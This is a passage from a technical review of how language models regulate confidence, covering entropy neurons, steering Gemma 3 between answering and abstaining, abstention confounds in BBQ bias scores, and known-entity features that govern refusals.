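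Agarwal and colleagues subtracted a direction that favours minus signs from the residual stream of Llama-3.3-70B. In integration by parts, on examples they had not used to find the direction, this changed 13 of 14 wrong minus signs to plus. It also turned correct minus signs into errors. The change looks like a correction in the 14 cases only because the experimenters had already selected signs that should have been plus. In Phi-4, where the lens located the choice of sign just as clearly, the same method changed almost none of the wrong signs.

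## Neurons that change certainty and leave the answer alone

Halving every logit lowers a model's confidence without changing its answer. Some language models contain individual neurons that do almost exactly this. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how these "entropy neurons" work, and most later research on them starts from that paper. The mechanism depends on the final normalisation, which every lens also uses, so it affects how much we can trust the confidence of a middle-layer reading.

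### How one neuron can shrink every logit

A neuron here is one unit of a multilayer perceptron. For each token, it computes a number called its activation, multiplies its output weights (a fixed vector) by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream. Most neurons in the last layer raise the logits of some tokens and lower those of others. An entropy neuron adds a long vector that barely changes the logits directly, because the unembedding shrinks vectors in that direction almost to zero.

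In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding's singular values drop sharply to nearly zero for about the last dozen directions. This is surprising because the unembedding turns only 768 numbers into 50,257 logits and would seem to need all 768. Stolfo and colleagues call the space these directions span an effective null space. In a true null space, a vector of any length would add exactly zero to every logit.

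The neuron acts through the final normalisation instead. Suppose the residual stream has only four numbers and its final vector without the neuron is (1, −1, 1, −1). The mean is 0 and the variance is 1, so LayerNorm leaves the vector unchanged. The unembedding's row for A is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), its row for B is half that, and its rows for C and D are zero. Multiplying the vector by these rows gives the earlier logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0. The neuron adds 1.73 × (1, 1, −1, −1), whose dot product with every row is zero.

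1. The vector becomes (2.73, 0.73, −0.73, −2.73), and its variance rises from 1 to 4.
2. LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation, which has risen from 1 to 2.
3. The part of the vector that supports A and B is now half as large, so the logits are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.
4. Softmax gives A a probability of 0.43 instead of 0.61, and A still leads.

More generally, if the rest of the vector has variance V and the neuron adds variance v at right angles to it, every logit is multiplied by

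√(V / (V + v))

To halve the logits, a neuron must therefore add three times the variance already there. Adding a fifth of the existing variance shrinks them by only about 9%. A neuron can also make the model more confident if its vector points against what the near-null directions already contain, because this reduces the total variance.

### Finding the neurons

Earlier researchers had noticed neurons like these in GPT-2 and suspected that they regulated the output in some way. Stolfo and colleagues looked for two properties in the last layer. The first is unusually large output weights. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them is probably doing something useful. The second is a nearly uniform direct effect on the logits, measured by

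LogitVar = variance, over all tokens t, of cos(w, u_t)

where w is the neuron's output weights and u_t is the unembedding's row for token t. A low value means that the neuron pushes every token's logit by about the same amount, which leaves the probabilities almost unchanged.

They then tested the proposed mechanism by ablation, replacing a neuron's activation with its average. The outcome was the change in loss, which is −ln of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. They computed this change twice. The total effect lets LayerNorm recalculate the standard deviation after the ablation. The direct effect holds the standard deviation at its original value, so the neuron can act only through the unembedding. The share of the effect that depends on normalisation is then

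1 − direct effect / total effect

In GPT-2 Small, the direct and total effects were about equal for 100 randomly chosen neurons but differed greatly for six entropy neurons. For some of the six, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small and Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama-2-7B. Normalisation accounted for about 80% of the neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and Llama-2-7B, but only 30% to 40% in the Pythia and Gemma models. More than half of the effect in the Pythia and Gemma models goes directly through the logits, so pure rescaling describes it poorly.

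Part of the difference may come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. Of two otherwise identical versions of Pythia 160M, the one trained with dropout had smaller singular values, especially among the last ten or so. A more pronounced null space would make it easier for entropy neurons to change the model's certainty without changing its answer.

### Entropy, loss and the top token

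In Llama-2-7B, Stolfo and colleagues ablated last-layer neurons over 4,000 tokens and recorded the output entropy and how often the top token changed. Entropy neurons stood out because ablating them changed the entropy but rarely changed the top token. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that ablating GPT-2 Medium's three strongest entropy neurons together lowered entropy by over 3% but changed the average loss by only 0.1%. The loss figure is weaker evidence that the predictions stayed the same, because increases on some tokens can cancel decreases on others.

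Such cancellation is likely, given what the neurons do. In the four-option example, halving the logits leaves the answer as A, but raises the loss from 0.49 to 0.85 if A is correct and lowers it from 2.49 to 1.85 if C is correct. On real text, neuron 2378, one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. After the fragment "Mes", for instance, GPT-2 wrongly predicted "otherapy" with high confidence, and the neuron's activation reduced the loss without changing the prediction.

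The same neuron is most active when text repeats itself, which makes GPT-2 very confident that the repetition will continue. Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens. Capping the neuron at its average activation from the first copy reduced entropy in the second copy by up to 70%. On natural text with short repeated phrases, the reduction was up to 20%. The neuron's activation also fell when they disabled the attention heads that copy repeated text, so it depends on the mechanism that produces the confident predictions. Capping other entropy neurons slightly increased entropy.

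### GPT-2 without the division

If entropy neurons work by changing the divisor in normalisation, they should stop working once it is fixed. Baroni and colleagues tested this by replacing the standard deviation in each of GPT-2's normalisation steps in turn with a constant, while continuing to train the model so that it could adjust. The resulting models predicted text nearly as well as the originals.

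In the altered GPT-2 Medium, the same three neurons still had large weights and a low LogitVar, but ablating them no longer changed entropy or loss. This is strong evidence for the mechanism. It also means that a neuron can have the weights of an entropy neuron without affecting entropy or loss.

The altered GPT-2 Medium was more confident than the original, with its average entropy down from 2.86 to 2.53 and its ECE up from about 2% to 3.4%. The disabled neurons may not be the cause, because the altered model also received extra training, which can raise confidence by itself. The results for GPT-2 XL include a version that received extra training but kept its normalisation.

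| GPT-2 XL | Entropy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.396 | 2.2% |
| Extra training, normalisation kept | 2.358 | 2.2% |
| Extra training, divisor fixed | 2.381 | 2.5% |

Here the extra training lowered entropy more when the model kept its normalisation, although holding the divisor constant made calibration slightly worse. Ablating the top three entropy neurons in the normally trained GPT-2 Small gave it the same entropy as the altered model, but their losses still differed by 2%. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the overconfidence has other causes as well.

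### Where the derivation is only approximate

The ignored directions have small singular values, but not zero, so the cutoff for the null space is partly a matter of choice. Stolfo and colleagues counted 12 of GPT-2 Small's 768 directions, while a later study counted 40. An entropy neuron adds a long vector, so even a weak connection to the logits can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks higher. If A leads B by 0.2 and the neuron raises B by 0.3 relative to A, B ends up ahead however much the logits shrink.

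These faint direct effects may explain Balogh's different account of two of the same neurons. Balogh describes neurons 2123 and 2910 in GPT-2 Small, both on Stolfo and colleagues' list, as part of a group of five that pushes the output towards common words such as "the" and "in". On the tokens where the group is most active, it supplies 54% of the length of the multilayer perceptron's output. Yet zeroing all five raised perplexity (e to the power of the average loss) by only 0.2%. Balogh attributes this to the residual stream overwriting their contribution. A simpler explanation is that much of that length lies in near-null directions, and the push towards common words comes from the rest.

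LayerNorm adds two complications. It subtracts the mean before dividing, so adding the same amount to every number in the vector doesn't change the output. A neuron's length therefore matters only after its mean is subtracted. LayerNorm also adds a learned constant, or bias, after the division, and this constant doesn't shrink with everything else.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) had already found, in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, that the constant in GPT-2 raises the probability of common words and lowers that of rare ones. Removing it from GPT-2 Small moved the average prediction much further from actual word frequencies, raising the KL divergence from 0.14 to 0.83. In GPT-2 XL, the divergence rose only to 0.17.

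When an entropy neuron shrinks the part of the logits that depends on context, word frequency gets relatively more weight, which can change the answer. Suppose a rare word A has a logit of 2, with 3 from the context and −1 from the constant, and a common word B has a logit of 1, all from the constant. Halving the context part lowers A to 0.5 and leaves B at 1, so the answer changes from A to B.

The complications from LayerNorm matter less for newer models. According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), most open language models released after 2023, including the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families, use RMSNorm, which neither subtracts the mean nor adds a constant. In those models, a change in the divisor alone cannot reorder the tokens.

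### Token-frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also describe a second kind of neuron that changes confidence by a more direct route. When a model is very unsure what comes next, word frequency is a sensible fallback. In Pythia 410M, outputs with higher entropy were indeed closer to the word frequencies in the training data. Token-frequency neurons move the output towards or away from these frequencies by changing each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency:

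new logit of token i = old logit + k · (ln f_i − average of ln f)

Here f_i is how often the token occurs, and k depends on the neuron's activation.

To identify these neurons, they ablated each last-layer neuron twice, once normally and once while holding the logits fixed along the frequency direction. For some neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, holding that direction fixed removed about 60% of the ablation's effect on loss. In Pythia 1B, ablating these neurons changed the distance between the model's predictions and word frequencies about as much as ablating entropy neurons did, but in GPT-2 Small the change was much smaller.

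Counterintuitively, one neuron in Pythia 410M brings the output closer to word frequencies by making common words less likely. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common words more often than they occur.

A token-frequency neuron can change the answer much more easily than an entropy neuron can, because it shifts each token's logit by an amount that depends on the token's frequency. Suppose A's logit is 1 higher than B's, but B is 100 times as common, so its log frequency is 4.6 higher. With k = 0.25, B gains 0.25 × 4.6 = 1.15 on A and overtakes it. This corrects an error only if the more common token is right. The risk should be smaller on multiple-choice questions if the option letters occur about equally often as answers.

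### Newer models and further training

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions, and this changes its confidence. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, asked whether entropy neurons cause this change. In Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, they took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights and selected the ten with the lowest LogitVar. Between eight and ten of these were the same before and after the further training, with very similar weights. They conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the change in confidence.

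That conclusion goes too far, because the comparison covers only weights. A neuron's effect also depends on how strongly it activates, which further training could change by altering earlier layers. Baroni and colleagues' altered models clearly show that a neuron's effect can't always be inferred from its weights. The overlap does show that further training doesn't build a new set of entropy neurons. Testing whether it uses the old ones differently would require ablating them in both versions of the model.

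The criteria are also uncertain in newer models. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) found that, unlike in GPT-2, the neurons in Llama-3-8B that write most into the near-null directions have smaller weights than other neurons. The researchers therefore dropped the requirement for large weights. The two studies' criteria probably select different neurons when applied to closely related Llama models.

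### When ablation changes answers

Tighidet and colleagues ablated entropy neurons in a setting where a changed answer is easy to see. Each prompt makes a false claim and then asks the model to complete the same sentence, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can give the answer it learned in training ("France"), copy the one in the prompt ("Italy"), or give some other answer. They replaced the neurons' activations with their averages and counted how often the answer moved between these categories. As a control, they did the same with 100 random sets of neurons. The table gives the share of all answers that changed category, then the share of "other" answers and the share of learned answers that became copies of the prompt's claim. The average for the random sets is in brackets.

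| Model | Any change of category | Other → copied | Learned → copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.3% | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |

Tighidet and colleagues interpret this as evidence that entropy neurons restrain copying from the prompt, which fits Stolfo and colleagues' finding that attention heads involved in copying drive these neurons. But in four of the five models, most of the evidence comes from the "other" answers. Only Mistral-7B and Phi-1.5 switched from learned answers to copied ones more often than they did with random neurons, and the difference in Phi-1.5 was slight. For example, Phi-1.5 changed its answer for Kentucky's official language from English to Japanese, the language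 stated in the prompt.

At most 1% of answers changed category, which supports the view that entropy neurons rarely change answers. The share of answers that changed may be higher, since a switch between two "other" answers doesn't count. Rescaling can't explain the changes that did occur, because the models always chose the most probable token and rescaling keeps the tokens in the same order. Something else must have reordered them, either the neurons' faint direct effect on the logits or, in models with LayerNorm, the constant. None of this made the models more accurate, because the claims they copied were false.

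Larger changes to the activations had much larger effects. When Tighidet and colleagues set the selected neurons in Llama-3-8B to the top of their usual range, 99.5% of the answers changed category. Llama uses RMSNorm, so only the direct effect could have reordered the tokens. In GPT-2, setting each neuron to its most common value changed 93.8% of answers, but setting it to its median changed just 0.2%, and this difference is hard to explain. The term "entropy neuron" therefore describes what these neurons do at ordinary activations. Pushing them far enough to change confidence substantially is likely to change some answers too.

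### What normalisation does to a lens reading

A lens divides each middle layer's vector by that vector's size. Two layers can contain the same support for A and B but different amounts of content that favours neither. In the toy example, the vector gives A a probability of 0.61 without the extra content and 0.43 with it. If these two vectors came from successive layers, the model would seem to lose confidence even though its support for A and B had not changed.

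This problem probably extends well beyond entropy neurons. For a question with four options, only three independent directions affect the differences between the options' logits. A typical vector has thousands of numbers, so nearly all of its content is irrelevant to which option is right. Information about grammar or later words still adds to the vector's size, which makes the reading less certain.

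The late fall in confidence that Joshi and colleagues found in Phi-2 could thus come from layers that enlarge the vector without weakening the evidence for the leading option. Their test of the weak directions couldn't rule this out. The ranking of the options within a layer is more reliable than their probabilities, because dividing all the logits by the same number doesn't change the ranking. A tuned lens could reduce the problem, because its matrix can shrink irrelevant directions before normalisation.

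One could test this at a middle layer, say layer 20, on a fixed set of questions.

1. Use the unembedding's singular values, after including the normalisation's learned scale, to split each vector into a near-null part and the rest.
2. Replace the near-null part with its average over all the questions, apply the lens, and record the top option and its probability.
3. Repeat this while holding the divisor at its original value.
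4. Repeat both readings with random directions in place of the near-null ones, matched for how much of the vector's variance they contain.

If confidence changes in the second step but not in the third, the near-null part affects it only through normalisation. In the toy example, removing the neuron's contribution completely returns A's probability to 0.61, but removing it while holding the divisor at 2 leaves the probability at 0.43. Comparing with random directions tests whether the near-null directions are special or whether any content of the same size would have the same effect. One could check the broader problem by applying the same procedure to all the content that doesn't distinguish between the four options.

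This would explain the lens reading but not what the model does with the near-null content. Testing that would require making the same replacement while the model runs and letting the remaining layers process the result. Those layers also normalise their input, so a smaller vector at layer 20 would amplify the rest of its content. The layers could then compute different updates and change the final answer, even though the replacement did not change the order of the options at layer 20.

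## Steering Gemma 3 between answering and abstaining

Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream while a model runs, which can change what the model does and not just how a lens reads it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* steered Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, towards answering or abstaining. As the share of questions it answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, the number of right answers more than doubled, but the number of wrong answers tripled.

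### The four phases

The Google DeepMind researchers turned 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, into multiple choice. A smaller Gemma model wrote three wrong options for each: one similar to the right answer, one dissimilar and one unrelated. For a question about who received an engineering award in 2010, the unrelated option was "Golden Gate". Gemma could therefore sometimes rule out an option without knowing the answer.

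In the first phase, the models had to pick one of the four options. Their answer probability, after temperature scaling, measured their confidence without any influence from the option to abstain. The second phase added abstention as a fifth option, and the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. The third phase repeated the second with steering. In the fourth phase, the prompt told the models to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%.

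The phases without steering also covered GPT-4o and two larger open models. In all four models, low confidence in the first phase predicted abstention in the second. For GPT-4o, confidence had at least nine times the effect of any other predictor tested, including the question's difficulty and how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text. Higher thresholds in the fourth phase also led to more abstention. GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it still answered rose by about 1.1 points for every 10-point increase in the threshold.

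Gemma was sensitive to the prompt's wording. With the prompt that worked for the other models, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and kept the one with which Gemma always abstained at a threshold of 100%, so Gemma's response to thresholds partly reflects the choice of prompt.

### Building the vector

To find a direction for steering, the researchers ran Gemma on a separate set of questions with the abstention option present. For each question they computed

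m = max(C_1, C_2, C_3, C_4) − C_5

where C_1 to C_4 are the probabilities of the four options after temperature scaling and C_5 is the probability of abstaining. Unlike the answer margin, m compares the best option with abstaining.

They then picked 25 questions with a high m and 25 with a low m. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, and each option number appeared about equally often in the two groups. In the high group, the best option had an average probability of 0.64 and abstaining had 0.12. In the low group, the averages were 0.29 and 0.27, so Gemma had come close to abstaining.

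The steering vector is the difference between the groups' average residual streams at the last token of the prompt:

v = average stream of the high group − average stream of the low group

The researchers scaled v to 3% of the stream's usual length at each layer and multiplied it by a strength between 0.5 and 2, so the largest edit was 6% of that length. They then ran Gemma on 500 questions not used to build the vector, adding v at one layer at a time, or subtracting it to steer the other way.

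Because the vector was built only from correct answers, it doesn't simply contrast right answers with wrong ones, and nothing in its construction would make it point towards the right option. The groups differ by design in how close Gemma was to abstaining, which could reflect its confidence in the answer, a general readiness to answer, or both. The researchers chose this contrast because practitioners usually build steering vectors in the setting where they will use them. A vector from the first phase, in which Gemma couldn't abstain, would have been stronger evidence about confidence itself. A later experiment on Gemma 4 steered by stated confidence instead.

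### Thirty more right answers, twenty-nine more wrong ones

Steering had the greatest effect around layer 31 of 62. The table gives averages over layers 30 to 40 at the two extreme strengths. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions.

| | Strongest push towards abstaining | Strongest push towards answering |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Coverage | 33.5% | 93.0% |
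| Accuracy among answered questions | 59.2% | 53.7% |
| Right answers per 100 questions | 19.8 | 49.9 |
| Wrong answers per 100 questions | 13.7 | 43.1 |

The last two rows follow from the two above them, since 33.5 × 0.592 = 19.8 and 93 × 0.537 = 49.9. The number of right answers per 100 questions rises from about 20 to about 50. If Gemma kept the answers it gave at the low extreme, 30.1 of the 59.5 additional answers (51%) were right.

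Whether this is an improvement depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, the two extremes score nearly the same, about 6 and 7 points per 100 questions. If a wrong answer loses two points, they score −8 and −36.

Gemma got 55.1% of questions right in the first phase, when it had to choose among the four options, and 53.7% when steered to answer nearly everything. The difference is within the margin of error, which is four or five points for a sample of 500 questions. This would be expected if steering mostly brought out the answers Gemma would give when forced to choose.

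Steering Gemma towards abstaining barely changed its accuracy on the questions it still answered. According to the supplement, the unsteered model answered 68.8% of the questions and got 60.5% of those right. (The breakdown printed beside these figures implies 72.8% and 57.1% instead, apparently because two numbers are swapped.) Steering removed about half of these answers, and 59.2% of the rest were right, which is within about two points of either accuracy figure.

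Using Gemma's own confidence to decide which questions to answer would probably have worked better than steering. The supplement gives two different AUROCs for its first-phase confidence, 0.63 and 0.81. If confidence has a bell-shaped distribution for both right and wrong answers, even an AUROC of 0.63 would give about 67% accuracy on the most confident third of the questions. The vector seems to have changed how often Gemma answered without making it much better at choosing when to answer.

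### Did Gemma keep its answers?

The 51% figure depends on the assumption that steering did not change the original answers. The paper reports totals for each steering strength but not how many individual answers changed, so some of the original answers may have changed too. If three of the original 20 right answers became wrong, for instance, about 33 of the additional answers (55%) must have been right.

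The unsteered phases give some reason to doubt that steering leaves the preferred answer unchanged. Gemma's preferred option from the first phase still ranked above the other three in the second phase on 77.5% of the questions it answered and 66.9% of those on which it abstained. So a new instruction and a fifth option changed its preferred answer on about a quarter of the questions. Steering might change fewer, because the prompt stays the same, but a vector added in the middle of the network can change the order of the options, which a temperature cannot do.

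The experiment also lacks a comparison with random vectors of the same length, which would help show how specific the effect is to this direction. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the results, since adding the vector made Gemma abstain less, subtracting it made Gemma abstain more, and the effect grew steadily with strength.

### A mediator that contains the outcome

The researchers wanted to know how the vector works. It might change Gemma's confidence, which then changes whether it abstains, or it might change the policy that turns a given level of confidence into a decision. They tried to separate the two by mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides an effect among intermediate variables, or mediators. Their mediator for confidence was

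M_1 = change in the best option's probability − change in the probability of abstaining

For policy, they fitted one curve relating the best option's probability to the chance of abstaining without steering, and another with steering. The mediator M_2 is the gap between the curves at the confidence Gemma had on that question. They then fitted

log-odds of abstaining = c′X + b_1 M_1 + b_2 M_2

where X is the steering strength. Each unit of strength raised M_1 by 0.107, and b_1 was −5.15, which gives an indirect effect of 0.107 × (−5.15) = −0.55. The total effect of steering was −0.82, so the researchers attribute 67.1% of it to a redistribution of confidence. Changes in policy account for another 26.2%. Controlling for the difficulty of the questions left the first share at about 70%.

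These percentages look more informative than they are, because M_1 is not independent of the outcome. Gemma always gave its most probable response, so it abstained when C_5 was larger than the best of the other four, which is to say when m was negative. M_1 is simply the change in m:

m with steering = m without steering + M_1

The sign of the left-hand side determines whether Gemma answers or abstains. Without steering, the best option had an average probability of 0.37 and abstaining had 0.25, so m is 0.12 for a question with those values. If steering produces an M_1 of −0.15, m falls to −0.03 and Gemma abstains, regardless of what caused the change inside the model. M_1's large share is therefore unsurprising.

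M_1 also can't distinguish doubt about the answer from a stronger inclination to abstain. Suppose the four options have probabilities of 0.37, 0.16, 0.12 and 0.10, abstaining has 0.25, and steering only adds 1.1 to the logit for abstaining. The probability of abstaining rises to 0.50 and that of the best option falls to 0.25. Gemma's relative support for the four answers doesn't change, so this is more naturally called a change of policy, but M_1 is −0.37 and the analysis counts it as a change in confidence. In the experiment, the two components of M_1 had a correlation of −0.89. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, such a correlation would tend to appear even if only the inclination to abstain had changed.

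Dividing each option's probability by the total for the four options would help. In the example, the best option's share is 0.49 before and after steering, which correctly shows that support for it hasn't changed. The researchers used this adjustment to compare the first two phases but don't report it for steering. Their experiment is good evidence that the vector controls whether Gemma answers, but weaker evidence that it does so by making Gemma more or less sure of a particular answer.

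### Predicting abstention without predicting correctness

In the supplement to *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, the researchers also trained linear probes on Gemma's activations at the last token of the prompt, just before it answers, using 1,999 first-phase questions. The best probe predicted whether Gemma's answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.59. The part of its signal that answer probability and stated confidence did not already cover predicted abstention in the second phase with an AUROC of 0.51, practically chance. The probe therefore found no hidden information about Gemma's errors that affected whether it abstained, though a better probe might.

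The same activations predicted abstention much better. The AUROC was still 0.77 after the researchers controlled for answer probability and stated confidence, and 0.75 after they also controlled for the probabilities of all four options, the margin between the top two, and entropy. Gemma had no option to abstain when the researchers recorded these activations, so it must already have represented something that later affected its choice.

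The researchers leave open what this is. It could partly reflect whether the model recognizes the names in a question, since some models have features that mark a name as known. Name recognition is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because activations at the end of the question, before the options appear, had an AUROC of only 0.62 after the same controls for confidence.

Similarly, Gemma's stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.53), but it predicted abstention somewhat better than answer probability did (R² of 0.175 against 0.143, with the same additional predictors in each case). Both results suggest that Gemma's choice to answer depends on something only loosely related to correctness. If the steering vector acts on this, that would explain why large changes in coverage had so little effect on accuracy.

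### When less bias means fewer answers

A change in coverage can also pass for a change in a model's preferences. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, studied this in BBQ, a benchmark for social stereotypes. Its ambiguous questions describe two people but give no basis for choosing between them, so the correct answer is "unknown". Its disambiguated questions add the missing information, and "unknown" becomes an error. On the ambiguous questions, the benchmark's bias score is

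bias = (share of questions on which the model picks a person) × (2 × share of those picks that fit the stereotype − 1)

If a model picks a person on 90% of the questions and 70% of its picks fit the stereotype, its score is 0.9 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.36. If it then picks a person only half as often, with the same preference, the score falls to 0.18.

The problem arises even without steering. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) compares two models with nearly equal scores on gender questions, 0.05 and 0.02. When the first model picked a person, it chose the stereotyped one 81% of the time, compared with 59% for the second model. The scores are close because both models rarely picked anyone, the first on 8% of the questions and the second on 13%.

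To try to reduce stereotyping, Li and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B using the direction given by the average difference in activations between stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers. They took the part of the residual stream that lies along this direction and subtracted 8 times that part. This leaves −7 times the original amount, whereas subtracting it once would have removed it.

The bias score on ambiguous questions fell in all 11 of BBQ's categories. For questions about age, it fell from 0.344 to 0.101, while the share of questions where the model picked a person fell from 97.9% to 65.2%. If the model's preferences had stayed the same, answering less often would have lowered the score to 0.229, which accounts for nearly half of the total fall. On disambiguated questions, where the bias score covers only the questions the model answered, the score fell in eight categories and by much less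 on average.

Steering suppressed answers almost as often when the question had an answer as when it didn't. In a sample from six categories, it changed the answer to "unknown" on 23.1% of ambiguous questions and 20.8% of disambiguated ones. The effect was most extreme for religion, where steering changed the answer to "unknown" on 83.2% of the answerable questions and accuracy on them fell from 0.484 to 0.084. The appendix describes 0.484 as an unsteered mean, so accuracy on the religion questions before steering may have been different.

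Accuracy among answered questions would not have shown this collapse. Of the answerable religion questions, the model picked a person on at most 16.8% and was right on 8.4%, so its accuracy on the ones it answered was at least 50%, slightly higher than without steering.

Abstention doesn't explain all the lost accuracy. On disambiguated age questions, accuracy fell by 17.9 points, from 65.4% to 47.5%, but the share of "unknown" answers rose only from 0% to 9.4%. Even if every new "unknown" replaced a right answer, at least 8.5 points of the loss must have come from the model switching from the right person to the wrong one. The edit also harmed the model more generally, raising perplexity on ordinary text from 11.6 to 57.4 at the same strength.

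Li and colleagues present these results as a stress test. The change in answer rate accounted for more than half of the change in stereotyped answers in only 17% of the 99 combinations of settings, and its median share was 4%. In Llama-3.2-3B, the same method hardly changed how often the model answered, yet the bias score on disambiguated questions fell in all six categories tested. One therefore has to check whether a lower bias score comes from abstention.

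A model can give fewer stereotyped answers simply by abstaining more often. As a control, Li and colleagues added an instruction to abstain to the prompt for age questions, without any steering. "Unknown" answers rose from 2.1% to 23.4%, and stereotyped answers fell from 52.1% to 32.4%.

Steering can also change preferences while leaving coverage nearly unchanged. Li and colleagues built another direction from the gradients of the option logits, which measure how each logit responds to small changes in the stream. On held-out questions, this direction changed the share of "unknown" answers by 0.5 points, compared with 7 points for the original direction. It also reduced stereotyped preferences more than the original did. Accuracy on disambiguated questions was 49.3% with the new direction, 45.8% with the original and 48.3% without steering.

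### Comparing at equal coverage

Gemma's accuracy is 59.2% when it answers a third of the questions and 53.7% when it answers nearly all of them. The difference could mean that steering changed some answers, or only that Gemma attempted harder questions. Comparing accuracy at equal coverage partly rules out the second explanation by holding the number of questions fixed. This involves ranking the questions by m at each steering strength and computing accuracy on the top 33.5%.

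If steering towards answering also gives about 59% accuracy on its top third, it has probably just moved the cutoff and left Gemma's ranking of the questions as good as before. An accuracy of 50% would mean that steering had damaged the ranking or the answers. If accuracy were 65%, the condition with the lower published accuracy would be better for anyone able to set a stricter cutoff.

Equal coverage doesn't guarantee that Gemma answers the same questions, since two rankings can put different questions in the top third. Counting how many of the 500 questions show a change in Gemma's preferred answer among the four would test directly whether the answers changed. The researchers already recorded enough probabilities for both comparisons in the mediation analysis.

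## Features that mark a name as known

Whether Gemma 3 answered or abstained depended partly on something other than its confidence in the options. One possible factor is whether a model recognises the name in the question. Several models contain features that respond to familiar or unfamiliar names. Strengthening the features for unfamiliar names can make a model decline to discuss a famous athlete, while strengthening those for familiar names can make it invent facts about someone who doesn't exist. The second effect is probably the clearest example of an intervention that stops a model from abstaining without giving it any knowledge.

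### Finding the features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates a model's vector as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. Each direction is called a feature, and its activation is how much of that direction the vector contains.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that separate names a model knows from names it doesn't, mainly in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had the model complete sentences about them, such as who directed *12 Angry Men*. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the names in between. For every feature, they then computed

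s = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

They calculated s for each feature separately on players, films, cities and songs, and kept the lowest of the four values, so a feature scored high only if it worked for all four. The feature with the highest score is the known-name feature. Reversing the subtraction gives the unknown-name feature, which responds to "20 Angry Men" and to an invented player called Wilson Brown.

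The features are informative but far from perfect. For 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 2B was active on 53% and the known-name feature on 6%.

### Steering refusals

Ferrando and colleagues took the features from the base model, which only predicts text, and used them to steer the chat version, which sometimes declines to answer. They added a feature's direction at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's instruction. The added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream, whereas the largest edit to Gemma 3 was 6% of the stream's length.

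On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the unknown-name feature raised refusals to almost 100%. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Editing the weights so that no component could write along the feature's direction greatly reduced refusals. The known-name feature had a much weaker effect. It made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss before. But over all 100 questions it lowered refusals only slightly, and in Llama 3.1 8B it didn't lower them at all.

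In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) repeated the steering towards refusal on 400 questions, and abstention rose from 33.0% to 79.0%. Ferrando and colleagues' method of counting refusals, which searches for stock phrases, gives 92.3% for the same steered responses, presumably because some contained both a stock phrase and an answer.

Part of the effect may come from blocking recall. Some attention heads in later layers copy facts, such as a player's team, from the name to the end of the prompt. The unknown-name feature reduced these heads' attention to the name, even when the name was known. The known-name feature increased their attention, but this can't help with Wilson Brown, because the model has no facts about him to copy.

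### Declining by default

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to decline to answer questions by default. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replies that it has no record of such a person. Features that promote this kind of reply are active for almost any user request, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. The same question about Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress both groups of features, and the model answers "basketball".

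Researchers tested this account by activating the known-answer features while the model processed the question about Batkin. The features that promote declining to answer became less active, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

A small example shows why this adds no knowledge. Suppose that declining to answer has a logit of 3 and five sports have logits of 1.2, 1.1, 1, 1 and 0.9. The model declines with a probability of 0.59, and the leading sport has a probability of only 0.10. If an intervention lowers the logit for declining to 0, the leading sport rises to 0.22 and becomes the answer. Its share of the probability among the five sports stays at 23%, so the model favors it over the other sports no more than before.

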